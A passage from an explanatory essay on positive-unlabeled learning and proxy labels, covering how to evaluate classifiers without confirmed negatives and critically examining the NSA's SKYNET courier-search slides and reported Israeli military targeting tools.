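|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed, past arrest | 100 | 100 (100%) | 50 (50%) |
| Heavily policed, no past arrest | 900 | 100 (11%) | 50 (5.6%) |
| Lightly policed, past arrest | 20 | 20 (100%) | 2 (10%) |
| Lightly policed, no past arrest | 980 | 180 (18%) | 18 (1.8%) |

Among people with no past arrest, those in the heavily policed neighbourhood are more likely to be arrested but less likely to offend. Police there have already caught half of the offenders, so a clean record is better evidence of innocence. Among people with a past arrest, everybody offends, so the neighbourhood predicts only arrest. Adding it to the model improves predictions of arrest and worsens predictions of crime:

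| Features | AUC for arrest | AUC for offending |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrest | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Past arrest and neighbourhood | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Including the neighbourhood is harmful only if the model uses it as a sign of crime. An analyst who knew the arrest rates could do better than leaving it out by dividing each score from the two-feature model by the neighbourhood's arrest rate, 0.5 or 0.1. This gives the true probabilities and raises the AUC for offending to 0.70.

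The paper's theorem also shows how strongly a feature must be related to the true outcome to be worth including. Suppose that, with the other features held fixed, the predicted proxy rises by a for each unit of the new feature and the true outcome rises by b on average. Write V for the average variance of the new feature among cases that are otherwise alike. Including the feature makes the predictions vary more, which adds a²V to the mean squared error, and the part of this variation that matches the true outcome removes 2abV. The change in error is therefore

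(a² − 2ab) · V.

If a is positive, adding the feature reduces the error only when b is greater than a/2, meaning that the true outcome rises more than half as steeply as the proxy. Opposite signs justify leaving a feature out, but a feature with the right sign can also increase the error if its relation to the true outcome is too weak. Under random labelling, a equals c times b and c can't exceed 1, so b is always greater than a/2 and an informative feature always helps. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a similar result for a proxy that differs from the true outcome only by independent noise.

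Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also describe a linear model in which β measures how strongly the neighbourhood affects behaviour, and they set the other three parameters to 0.4. When β is 0, their formulas give a mean squared error for behaviour of 0.98 without the neighbourhood and 1.14 with it. Predicting the average for everybody would give an error of 1, so the model that includes the neighbourhood does worse than that. The signs are opposite only while β is below about 0.09, but leaving the neighbourhood out gives the smaller error until β reaches about 0.38.

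With real data, the analyst can calculate a but usually not b. The researchers had records of 25,918 felony arrests in one US county, which included later arrests but not later crimes, so they simulated the crimes under a range of assumptions. Leaving out the location of the arrest improved predictions if people from heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age and record, but made them worse if those people were sufficiently more likely to offend. The arrest data can't show which assumption is true.

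The hospital data include a direct measure of need, so Zanger-Tishler and colleagues could test the idea on a synthetic version released by Obermeyer and colleagues. They trained one model to predict cost from 150 features and another from 128 of them, without past costs, age, sex or race. For every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. It also selected more Black patients. Because the researchers removed 22 features at once, the test doesn't show which of them had made the selection worse.

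The remaining features can be biased too. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, point out that health data measure both outcomes and features imperfectly. Records show a past diagnosis or arrest only if somebody looked for the illness or crime.

### What feature-importance scores show

A simple way to measure a feature's importance is to retrain the model without it and see how much performance falls. Other methods shuffle the feature's values among the cases, or add up how well a forest's splits on that feature separate the labels. When an analyst has only the labels to test against, all these methods measure how much the feature helps predict the label. In the arrest example, leaving out the neighbourhood lowers the AUC for arrest by 0.07, so the neighbourhood looks useful. Leaving it out also raises the AUC for offending by 0.05,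 but an analyst would need to know who had offended to calculate that.

Importance scores can still suggest what to question. In GIJN's *How Machine Learning Can (And Can't) Help Journalists*, Peter Aldhous, the reporter behind the spy-plane search, says he wouldn't be happy using methods in journalism without knowing what they were doing. The weight on turning rate made sense for surveillance planes, but the reporters could also have taken it as a sign that the model would flag other planes that circle. A large weight on squawk codes would have been a reason to retrain the model without them. But people are less likely to question a feature that seems plausible. In a model of a plant's habitat, a high score for distance to a road would look odd, but a high score for fertile soil would not, even if the soil only indicated where the towns were.

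A feature with a low importance score can still be harmful. If two features carry the same information, removing either one alone barely changes the model's predictions, so both look unimportant. Importance scores also can't measure the effect of a trait that isn't among the features. Race would have had no score in the hospital software, although the software's errors differed by race.

An analyst can check whether a feature marks survey effort by training a second model on the same features to predict which cases people examined. Phillips and colleagues did much the same to measure the bias in their records. A feature that matters in both models needs a closer look, although it may also mark the class. This comparison doesn't help with lookalikes, because turning rate would score high whether the circling planes carried cameras or skydivers. The reporters could tell them apart only by investigating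 the planes the model flagged.

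## How can anyone check the model without confirmed negatives?

An analyst who has only labeled positives and an unlabeled crowd can estimate a classifier's recall directly, and its precision and AUC by assuming a prevalence. All these estimates depend on the labeled positives being a random sample of all positives. If some positives were easier to find than others, the estimates can make the worse of two models look better. The surest remedy is to determine the true class of a random sample of the crowd.

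### Recall, precision and AUC

Under random labelling, the labelled positives are a representative sample of all positives, so the share of them that a model flags estimates its recall. The analyst has to keep the positives used for this estimate out of training, because a model can memorise the ones it has seen. In the region with 1,200 woods, a bird lives in 240 and birdwatchers have recorded it in 48, of which 36 are old. The rule "flag old woods" has an estimated recall of 36/48, or 0.75, which is also the true value.

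Precision requires the prevalence π. Write F for the share of all cases that the model flags. The positives it flags make up π · recall of all cases, so

precision = π · recall / F.

The rule flags a sixth of the woods. With the true prevalence of 0.2, its estimated precision is 0.2 × 0.75 / 0.167, or 0.9, which is correct. But the estimate is proportional to the prevalence the analyst assumes. The labels in this region are compatible with any prevalence from 0.04 to 0.22, so the precision could be anywhere from 0.18 to 1. Counting every unlabeled wood as empty gives the lowest estimate, 0.18.

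For AUC, the analyst can calculate how often a labelled positive scores above a random member of the crowd. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* shows how to correct the result for hidden positives. With probability π the crowd member is itself positive, and the labelled case then wins half the time on average. Otherwise the crowd member is negative, and the labelled case wins with a probability equal to the true AUC. Therefore

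AUC(labelled against crowd) = π/2 + (1 − π) · AUC, and AUC = (AUC(labelled against crowd) − π/2) / (1 − π).

A model that ranks old woods first, then young woods, then plantations has an AUC of 0.883 against all 1,200 woods. The correction raises this to 0.979, the true value. Before correction, even a perfect model could score only 1 − π/2, or 0.9. *Fast Nonparametric Estimation of Class Proportions in the Positive-Unlabeled Classification Setting* (Zeiberg, Jain and Radivojac, 2020) warns that true performance can "wildly differ" from uncorrected figures.

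Wrong labels distort recall too. Suppose a fifth of a museum's 1,200 records are misidentified birds from random empty woods. Old woods then supply 725 of the records, and the rule's recall appears to be 0.60 instead of 0.75. *Recovering True Classifier Performance* also gives formulas for this case, but the analyst needs to know both π and the share of labels that are correct.

### Choosing between models

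Often the analyst only wants to know which of two models is better. The correction for AUC is the same straight line for every model, so it can't change their order. The order by F1 score can change, because substituting the formula for precision into F1 gives

F1 = 2π · recall / (π + F).

| Rule | Recall | F | F1 if π is 0.04 | F1 if π is 0.2 | Recall² / F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag old woods | 0.75 | 0.167 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 3.4 |
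| Flag old and young woods | 1 | 0.267 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 3.8 |

An analyst who believes the bird is rare would choose the first rule, and one who knows the true prevalence would choose the second. The last column shows a common substitute for F1 that Bekker and Davis describe. It equals precision times recall divided by π, so it is high only when both are high, and the analyst can calculate it without knowing π. But it is higher for the second rule whatever the prevalence, even when F1 is higher for the first.

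Zeiberg and colleagues list measures for which an analyst can find the best cutoff without knowing π. One is the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates on positives and on negatives. It is lowest where recall exceeds the false positive rate by the most, and this difference equals (recall − F) / (1 − π). Because 1 − π is the same at every cutoff, the cutoff with the largest recall − F has the lowest balanced error rate, whatever π is.

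*Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Claesen, De Smet and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which even the order of two models by AUC depends on the share of positives in the crowd. Model 1 scores 72.5 percent and model 2 scores 73.2 if the crowd contains no positives, but they score 75.5 and 74.7 if a tenth of the crowd is positive. For the second case, the formula above would give 75.0 and 75.8, which keeps the order. The difference may come from an adjustment that the paper's method makes when the top of a ranking contains fewer unlabeled cases than the expected number of hidden positives. According to the paper, such a shortage means that the assumed share of positives, or the estimate of recall, is too high.

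Claesen and colleagues' method is more useful for turning a range of possible prevalences into a range of possible performance. They tested it on forest data with 1,000 labelled positives and an unlabeled crowd of 39,000, about 49 percent of it positive. When they assumed a share of positives up to a fifth too low or too high, the bounds were close to the model's true performance. The bounds were wider for precision than for the false positive rate, and they consider precision estimates of limited use when the analyst has only a rough idea of the prevalence.

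### Benchmarks with hidden classes

Researchers who develop PU methods usually start from fully labelled data and hide the classes. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, for example, used the true classes of the crowd only to score its model. But Wang and colleagues found that many methods also use confirmed negatives earlier, to choose settings or decide when to stop training. Real users have no confirmed negatives to use this way, and if they did, they could simply train on them.

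Wang and colleagues tested two ways of choosing a model that use only labelled positives and a crowd. One is the uncorrected AUC, which they call the proxy AUC. The other is the proxy accuracy:

2π · recall + (1 − F).

Proxy accuracy is the true accuracy plus π. Since π is the same for every model, the model with the highest proxy accuracy is also the most accurate, given enough data. The table shows the accuracy of the chosen models on a set of small photographs, with one column for each way of choosing among versions of the same method.

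| Method | Chosen by proxy accuracy | Chosen by proxy AUC | Chosen with the true classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dist-PU, adapted to a single sample | 87.1% | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| Non-negative risk, adapted to a single sample | 85.5% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| LBE | 82.7% | 73.6% | 85.0% |
| P3MIX-E | 72.7% | 50.0% | 74.0% |
| Holistic-PU | 50.2% | 50.0% | 81.8% |

Choosing settings by proxy accuracy instead of the true classes lowered performance by less than three percentage points for every method in this test except Holistic-PU, which dropped by more than 30. An earlier comparison that chose its settings with the true classes could therefore have made Holistic-PU look far better than it would be for a user who doesn't have them.

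Proxy AUC is a poor guide when the user needs yes/no decisions. The versions of P3MIX-E chosen using proxy AUC had an average AUC of 0.926, among the better results for ranking, but their accuracy was 50 percent and their F1 score was 0.667. A model that flagged every photograph would have the same accuracy and F1 score if half the photographs were positive. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend selecting models by the measure that matters in use. They labelled positives at random, so the assumption behind both proxies held.

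Applied researchers often can't look up the true classes of unlabeled examples. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a search for illicit massage businesses using data on people's movements. It has no confirmed negatives, so its main measure is the share of "spies" (known positives hidden in the crowd) that the model recovers. This share estimates recall, but a model that flagged every business would recover every spy, so the figure is informative only alongside the share of all businesses flagged. The spies also come from known cases, so if investigators mostly find one type of business, the test will mostly measure how well the model finds that type.

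### When the test labels are biased

In the example of two districts with 10,000 residents each, 200 people in district A and 400 in district B are ill, but clinics have diagnosed 100 in A and only 40 in B. Suppose an analyst tests two models, one that ranks A higher and one that ranks B higher, and sends a screening van to the district each model ranks first. The analyst knows the true prevalence is 3 percent and applies the formulas above.

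| Measure | A first, estimated | A first, true | B first, estimated | B first, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Precision | 4.3% | 2% | 1.7% | 4% |
| AUC | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.59 |

The wrong model scores best on every estimate. Labelled cases are most concentrated where e(x) · p(y = 1 | x) is highest, so a model that ranks cases by this product, as a positive-versus-unlabeled classifier learns to do, gets the best possible score in such a test. Holding back some of the diagnoses for testing doesn't expose the problem, because they have the same bias as the diagnoses used for training, and more data would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong model.

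Phillips and colleagues showed the same reversal with real species. They used separate surveys to score Maxent models of 226 species in two ways. One score compared the sites where surveyors had found a species with random sites, and the other compared them with sites where surveyors had looked but not found it.

| Background used in training | AUC against random sites | AUC against surveyed absences |
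|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.820 | 0.728 |
| Target group | 0.717 | 0.757 |

Correcting for survey effort raises the AUC by 0.029 when models are tested against recorded absences, but appears to lower it by 0.103 when they are tested against random sites. An ecologist with no absence data would therefore have rejected the corrected models, which were better.

The comparison with random sites went wrong because the survey sites shared much of the training records' bias. In Ontario, a model of where people had recorded birds could also distinguish the survey sites from random sites, with an AUC of 0.92. A species model could therefore score well by recognising the kinds of places that people visit. Doing so helps much less when the model is tested against recorded absences, because surveyors visited those sites too. Phillips and colleagues suggest that the same mistake may explain why a 2006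 study by Lütolf and others found that a similar correction made models worse.

Outside knowledge about the labelled cases can sometimes replace negatives. Kumagai and colleagues estimate AUC from biased labels when someone can state, for each labelled positive, how likely a case like it is to be positive. Training on their estimate still leads to the best ranking if these confidence figures are wrong, as long as they are in the right order. This reduces the effect of the bias only if the same uneven searching hasn't misled the person supplying the figures.

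### Checking a random sample of the crowd

If someone finds out the true class of randomly chosen cases, it no longer matters how the original positives got their labels. Testing 1,000 random residents of each district would find about 20 ill people in A and 40 in B. No number of existing diagnoses could show which district has more illness, but these 2,000 tests very probably would, because the difference of 20 is 2.6 times its standard deviation.

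Random checking takes a lot of work when positives are rare. If 0.3 percent of a crowd were positive, 1,000 random checks would find none about 5 percent of the time, because 0.997 multiplied by itself 1,000 times is about 0.05. Finding no positives in 1,000 checks therefore shows only that the prevalence is probably below 0.3 percent, which in a crowd of a million could still mean nearly 3,000 positives.

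Measuring a rare event well takes many more checks. Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, describe two rules of thumb for error rates. The looser one asks for at least 10 errors, which leaves an uncertainty of about 62 percent in either direction. The stricter one, from evaluations of speaker recognition, asks for 30, which by the same calculation leaves about 36 percent. The same arithmetic applies to counting positives:

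| Prevalence | Checks to find about 10 positives | Checks to find about 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 300 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 300,000 |

At five minutes each, 30,000 checks would take 2,500 hours. Recall is the hardest measure to estimate this way because only the positives in the sample contribute to it. If the model flags 20 of the 30 positives, the estimated recall is 0.67, but its standard deviation is 0.09.

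Related cases provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Dai and colleagues studied a face recognition test with 3,531 people and 15.6 million comparisons between images of different people. Many comparisons involve the same person, and someone whose face is easily confused with others can cause several errors. At the strictest setting they examined, the comparisons provided only as much information as about 2.7 million independent ones. For the same reason, we would learn less about a region from 1,000 checks in ten neighbouring woods than from 1,000 checks spread across it.

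A check also has to establish correctly whether the bird is present. If surveyors notice the bird on only four in five visits to occupied woods, a random survey with a single visit to each wood will underestimate prevalence by a fifth. Repeat visits to some of the woods can show how often surveyors miss it.

### Checking by score band

Precision is easier to measure than recall because the checker needs to examine only flagged cases. Dai and colleagues wanted to know how many people in the face recognition test also appeared in a large training set. Their software flagged 14.3 percent of the test subjects. A human check of 100 flagged people, weighted by score band, confirmed 69.2 percent, which implies that about 9.9 percent of the test subjects were in the training set, not counting anyone the software missed.

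To estimate recall as well, the checker can divide the whole crowd into bands by score, check some cases in each, and scale up the results. The example below has 100,000 cases and a model that flags the top band.

| Score band | Cases | Checked | Positives found | Estimated positives in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1,000 | 200 | 120 | 600 |
| Middle | 9,000 | 300 | 10 | 300 |
| Bottom | 90,000 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

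The estimated precision is 120/200, or 0.6, and the estimated recall is 600/900, or 0.67. Recall has to be calculated from the scaled counts. Averaging the recall of each band would be meaningless, because the model flags everything in the top band and nothing in the others. A simple random sample of 1,000 would have included only about 10 flagged cases and 9 positives.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the bottom band. Even with no positives found in 500 checks, its prevalence could be as high as about 0.6 percent, or 540 positives, which would lower the recall to 0.42. Reducing that limit to 54 positives would take about 5,000 checks. Skipping the band because of its low scores could miss positives. For example, if birdwatchers never visit swamps, a model trained on their sightings will give swamps low scores, and any birds living there will be in the bottom band.

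*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) measures how much score bands can help. The Reserve Bank of Australia uses a language model to find paragraphs about wages in its notes of meetings with firms. Only 7 percent of paragraphs score above 0.9, so a random sample of 600 would include about 42 of them. The paper simulates 400,000 paragraphs and compares checking 600 at random with checking 60 in each of ten score bands, repeating both methods 1,000 times.

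| Measure | True value | Spread, random checks | Spread, checks by band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.950 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Precision | 0.908 | 0.045 | 0.036 |
| F1 | 0.928 | 0.030 | 0.021 |

The paper calls the spreads variances, but they are about the size expected of standard deviations. If they are standard deviations, random sampling would need about six times as many checks to estimate recall equally well. The simulation assumes that low-scoring paragraphs are very rarely about wages, as spot checks had suggested. The lowest band holds about 70 percent of the paragraphs but gets only 60 checks, so a single positive found there would stand for about 4,700 paragraphs and lower the estimated recall from 0.95 to about 0.8.

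The checker can also give likely errors within each band a higher chance of selection. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) uses this method to estimate a classifier's error rate. Each checked case counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, which keeps the estimate unbiased. On handwritten digits, where the classifier made errors on 1 percent of cases, 100 of these checks estimated the error rate as accurately as about 900 random ones. The gain was usually smaller. On a breast cancer dataset, 50 checks matched about 80 random ones, and favouring likely errors without using bands did slightly worse than random sampling. The version without bands did better on a different set of digits.

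Scores can also improve an estimate after the checks. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) describes a correction that takes the average score of all cases in a band and adds the average difference between the true result and the score among the checked cases. An analyst can reduce the correction if the scores are a poor guide, but using the same few checks to decide how much can bias the estimate. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) recommends always sampling by band and, if the sample is already a simple random one, using the scores afterwards.

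Even with these methods, it can be hard to find enough rare positives. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for violations in records of AI agents taking tests. For each benchmark, the researchers aimed to have people check 25 records that the scanner had flagged and 25 that it hadn't. They wanted 100 confirmed violations in total but struggled to reach that number, and their estimates of the scanner's recall were very uncertain.

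## How did the deployer's judgments enter systems that search for suspects?

Intelligence agencies in the United States and Israel have used classifiers to search large populations for people who resemble known suspects. Someone at the agency has to choose the labelled suspects, the crowd, the features, the cutoff and the test, and each choice affects whom the model flags.

Suppose an agency trains a model to separate labelled suspects from an unlabeled crowd by minimising

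J = w · L(P, +) + L(U, −),

where L(P, +) is the average loss on the suspects, L(U, −) is the average loss on the crowd treated as negative, and w is the weight the agency gives to the suspects. With log loss and enough data, the score h(x) satisfies

h(x) / (1 − h(x)) = w · p(x | labelled) / p(x | crowd).

If the agency flags everyone who scores above a cutoff t, it flags a person when

p(x | labelled) / p(x | crowd) > k, where k = t / ((1 − t) · w).

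This rule does not define a suspect. The choice of labelled cases determines the numerator of the ratio, and the choice of crowd determines the denominator. The features determine which people the model scores as similar, and k determines how strong the similarity must be.

Suppose four of seven known couriers often travel between two cities, but only one in a thousand residents does. The ratio of the two rates is 571, so the model treats the journey as strong evidence. If the crowd consisted of lorry drivers, four fifths of whom make the journey, the ratio would be 0.71 and the journey would slightly lower suspicion.

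### Seven phones and a random crowd

SKYNET was a US National Security Agency (NSA) program that searched Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. The Intercept (2015) published slides about it that Edward Snowden had leaked. In one set, NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), the analysts ask whether they could use the phones of a "handful" of couriers to find other phones that "behave similarly".

The labelled positives were seven pairs of a phone number and a SIM card's identity number, belonging to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The crowd was 100,000 phone identifiers drawn at random from Pakistan. The analysts assumed that none of these belonged to targets. They then wanted to scan all the identifiers seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, about 55 million.

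Assuming that everyone in the random sample is innocent hardly affects the measured error rates when couriers are this rare. If 550 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, a sample of 100,000 would include about one of them. But the sample would also include only about one journalist who meets militants if there were 550 of them, so the model would have almost no examples of how such journalists differ from couriers.

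The analysts' first detector averaged the couriers' features and scored other phones by how close they were to that average. In initial experiments, it could be set so that the false alarm rate and the miss rate were both between 10 and 20 percent. It did "much worse" when the crowd excluded phones seen outside the two countries and phones belonging to the US and its closest intelligence allies. The excluded phones had probably been easy to tell from the couriers' phones, so including them had made the detector look better than it was.

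The features were 80 measurements of travel, social contacts and daily routine. According to The Intercept, another set of slides gives examples such as travelling from Peshawar to Lahore and back within a month, receiving calls but making none, and frequently swapping SIM cards or handsets. The analysts didn't trace who had called the known couriers, because they wanted to find phones used in similar ways, whether or not their owners were in contact with the couriers.

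With so few positives, some of the 80 features will look informative by chance. If all 80 were independent yes/no traits, each present in half the population, six couriers would all share or all lack an average of 2.5 of them by chance. The analysts guarded against this by leaving out each courier in turn, training on the other six and checking how highly the missing one ranked. This test can't show whether the seven are typical of all couriers. If several worked in the same network, a model trained on six might find the seventh easily but miss couriers who work in other ways.

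The table gives the analysts' results. "Outgoing" means a method used only features of outgoing activity. Mean reciprocal rank averages 1/rank over the couriers, so a courier in second place contributes 0.5 and one in hundredth place contributes 0.01.

| Method | False alarm rate when half the couriers are missed | Mean reciprocal rank | Phones already under surveillance in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
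| Random guessing | 50% | 1/23,000 | 0.64 |
| Average courier, all features | 20% | 1/18,000 | – |
| Average courier, outgoing | 43% | 1/27,000 | – |
| Random forest, outgoing | 0.18% | 1/9.9 | 5 |
| Random forest with extra labelled phones | 0.008% | 1/14 | 21 |

### What the false alarm rate means in people

At a false alarm rate of only 0.18 percent, the system would wrongly flag 99,000 of 55 million phones. Adding the extra labelled phones reduces the number to 4,400. The number of people would be somewhat smaller, since some people own several phones. How many of the flagged phones would belong to couriers depends on how many couriers there are, which can't be determined from the labels or the crowd.

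| Couriers' phones among the 55 million | Couriers' phones found | Share of flagged phones that are couriers', at 0.18% | Same share, at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

If 1,000 of the phones belonged to couriers, the agency would flag 198 other phones for each courier's phone it found at the higher false alarm rate. Hosni and Vulpiani (2017) remark in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data* that the lower rate would be exceptionally good for a spam filter, but that even this rate is far from good for a system that could expose innocent people to accusations or death. The acceptable rate depends on what happens to the people flagged, and the model has no information about that.

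Missing half of the couriers was also a choice, since the analysts wrote that the false alarm rate was very low "if we're allowed to miss half of them". The test was too small to place that cutoff precisely, because finding four of seven couriers is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 18 to 90 percent. The lower false alarm rate is also uncertain, because it is based on only eight phones in the crowd of 100,000. That crowd was a random sample, so the true number of false alarms in the full population could be anywhere between about 1,900 and 8,700.

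The slides contain no evidence that the NSA acted on a list of 99,000 phones. When the analysts looked at individual results, they examined the 500 highest scores. The 99,000 is therefore an estimate of how many phones the cutoff would flag across the whole population, not a count of people the agency treated as terrorists.

### Choosing labels by the features

To get more training data, the analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and collected the phone numbers in the matching reports. They kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. A number in such a report could belong to a courier's brother or driver instead of a courier, so some of the new positives may have been wrong.

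Selecting the phones by their travel patterns was partly circular because travel was among the features. Suppose the reports mention 100 phones, 40 belonging to couriers and 60 to other people, and half of each group travels frequently. If the analysts keep only the frequent travellers' phones, they have 20 from couriers and 30 from others. The proportion of couriers is still 40 percent, so the selection has not helped identify them. But every labelled phone now belongs to a frequent traveller. If one in a thousand phones in the crowd does too, the model can recognise all 50 labelled phones at a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent just by flagging frequent travellers.

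Part of the improvement, from 0.18 to 0.008 percent, may still be genuine. The seven couriers did travel more than most people, and extra examples could have helped the model detect this. The slides don't show whether the analysts tested only on the seven or also on the added phones. If they tested only on the seven, the lower rate shows that the model became better at finding at least some of them. If they also tested on the added phones, the rate would have fallen partly because they had picked those phones for a pattern the model could detect.

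Mean reciprocal rank got worse, from 1/9.9 to 1/14. This measure depends mostly on the few couriers nearest the top, so adding the phones seems to have moved those couriers down the list while moving lower-ranked ones up. The analysts' closing slide gives the lower false alarm rate from the version with the added phones, but its mean reciprocal rank of "~1/10" matches the version without them.

### The journalist and the existing targets

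Among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide gives this ranking only for phones that had been to both cities, although some later accounts describe Zaidan as the highest scorer overall. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and adds that he works for Al Jazeera. Zaidan denied belonging to either group.

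The Intercept notes that Zaidan already had a number on a US terrorism watch list, so the suspicion did not start with the model. The analysts presented him as an example of what the program could do. But Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times, and he explained in The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015) that contact with all sides was part of the job. Files from bin Laden's compound suggest that al-Qaeda regarded him as a journalist. In one letter, bin Laden suggested a date for Zaidan's documentary but told his deputies not to get involved in how it was run.

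Hosni and Vulpiani observe that Zaidan was certainly "linked" to al-Qaeda if interviews count as a link, but not if the word means working towards its goals. Phone records can show that two people travel the same road and call the same towns, but not why. Zaidan would have been a correct result if the analysts had wanted everyone in contact with al-Qaeda, but they were looking for couriers, and the slides offer no evidence that he was one.

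The analysts also checked how many high-scoring phones the agency had already selected for surveillance. They found 21 in the top 500, which led them to believe they were "on the right track". Random guessing would have found 0.64 on average, so the model picked phones already under surveillance at about 33 times the random rate. The 0.64 figure implies that the agency was already watching about 70,000 of the 55 million phones.

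This is good evidence that the model could find phones like those the agency already watched, but weaker evidence that it could find couriers. The legible part of the list included alleged members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, members of Pakistan's intelligence service, and someone identified only as "Sikh Extremist". The count rose from 5 to 21 when the analysts added phones from intelligence reports to the training data. The agency was probably watching some of those phones already, and if the analysts left them among the 55 million, the model could score well by picking out its own training examples.

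The other 479 phones in the top 500 were not under surveillance. The analysts reported that they had "discovered" many such phones with interesting travel patterns. If watched phones count as confirmations and unwatched phones count as discoveries, no phone in the top 500 can count as a mistake. The analysts would have had to investigate a random sample of the 479 to estimate precision. They did call their results preliminary and wrote that much remained to be done.

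### The dispute over SKYNET

The slides drew wide attention in February 2016, when the technology site Ars Technica suggested that the program might have led to the deaths of innocent people. Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, gave the main technical criticism. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) quotes his warning that there were very few known terrorists to learn from, and that testing on the training records would make the results worthless. He told SC Magazine that random forests are a good method but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative.

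The warning about reusing records doesn't apply to the seven couriers, since the analysts left each one out of training before testing on it. It may apply to the crowd, because the slides don't make clear whether the 100,000 phones in the test were the same ones used to train the random forest. A random forest tends to give low scores to cases it was trained on as negatives, so testing on them would make the false alarm rate look too low.

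Others disputed the suggestion that SKYNET chose people to kill. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* reports that Martin Robbins of the Guardian questioned whether and how the agency's results had influenced targeting. The article says the program is unlikely to have selected targets alone, and that analysts would more likely use such scores alongside other intelligence. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* adds that the agency may have improved or abandoned the method after 2012. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about how it used the results. The slides describe a design and some early tests, but no published document connects a SKYNET score to a particular strike.

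Combining a score with other sources protects people only if those sources are independent. An analyst who sees a high score, looks up the phone's travel record and finds frequent trips to Peshawar has counted the same evidence twice. Just Security also warns that belonging to a suspect network is not enough to make somebody a lawful target, because direct participation in hostilities depends largely on a person's actions. For a military planner, "moves like a courier" would therefore be a proxy label for a lawful target even if every known courier were correctly identified.

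### Unit 8200's search from a list

In February 2023 the commander of the AI centre at Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, described one of the centre's tools at a conference at Tel Aviv University. He was identified only as Colonel Yoav. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* quotes him as saying that the tool could locate dangerous people from "a list of previously incriminated people". It took seconds to do a search that had once taken hundreds of investigators weeks. During the 2021 war in Gaza, the unit's AI tools helped to produce 200 new targets, and the unit updated the system about 150 times.

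In Ynetnews's account of the same talk, the tool picks dangerous people out of a pool fed into it, and in 2021 it found leaders of rocket units in "a large pool of known militants". The two accounts may describe the two inputs that positive-unlabeled learning needs, a list of positives and a crowd to search. The number of false alarms would depend on which crowd was searched. If 200 people led rocket units, they would be 1 percent of 20,000 known militants but only 0.02 percent of a million residents. The same false alarm rate would produce about 50 times as many false alarms among the residents.

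Human Rights Watch analysed the presentation and identifies the method as "positive unlabeled learning", with the general population as the crowd. Its explanation loosely equates unlabeled data with negative data, and it argues that the method relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork" because so much of the data is unconfirmed. That criticism is too broad for the method in general, which did well on proteins when the classes were easy to separate and researchers could check the results. It is stronger for this use, because the people on a military's list are those its surveillance happened to find, and outsiders can't check the rest.

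In April 2024, the Israeli publication +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call reported that the Israeli military was using a system called Lavender to choose people to attack in Gaza. They based their account on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers. Emelie Andersin, a legal scholar, summarises many of the reported details in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*. The military disputes the account. The table compares the three descriptions.

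| | Tool in the 2023 talk (described publicly by an officer) | Lavender (reported from interviews) | Lavender (the military's statements) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | People already incriminated | Data labelled with attributes of Hamas members | Several intelligence sources |
| Output | More suspects | A score from 1 to 100 for each person | Cross-referenced information for analysts |
| Scale | Part of a set of tools that produced 200 targets in 2021 | At least 37,000 names in the first six weeks of the war | Not stated |
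| Human check | Not stated | Sometimes about 20 seconds | Independent examination by analysts |

Human Rights Watch believes that the tool in the talk is either Lavender or another tool with the same underlying technology. This inference rests on the resemblance between a tool that searches from a list of suspects and one that scores residents on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, both linked to Israeli military intelligence. The inference is plausible, but none of these published accounts includes a document or official statement confirming it.

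Descriptions of Lavender's method also differ. Andersin calls it supervised learning. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) describes a system in which people specify the attributes of a Hamas member and the machine finds matches. In a model trained on labelled suspects, by contrast, people choose the examples and the software calculates how much weight each attribute gets. "Supervised" and "positive-unlabeled" could describe the same training run if the developers treated everyone not labelled a suspect as a negative, but not if they had confirmed negatives. The published accounts don't establish whether they had.

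The uncertainty remains in more recent work. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on the military use of these systems, notes that information about Lavender still comes mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts.

### Who counted as an operative

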